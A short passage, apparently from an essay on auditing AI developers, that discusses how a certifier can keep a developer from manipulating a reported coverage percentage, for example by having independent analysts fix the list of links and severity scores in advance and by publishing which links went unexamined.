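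The certifier can prevent some of this by having independent analysts set the list of links and the severity scores before anyone decides what to examine, and by keeping the same level of detail from year to year. An urgent security update could trigger a quick retest without counting against the developer. But independent analysts cost money, and they would have to learn about the shop from the people whose work they are measuring.

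Publishing the list of unexamined links next to the percentage would make manipulating the percentage less rewarding. A buyer who reads that nobody examined how the developer installs new models can ask about that directly, whether the stated coverage is 40 per cent of the loop or 64 per cent.
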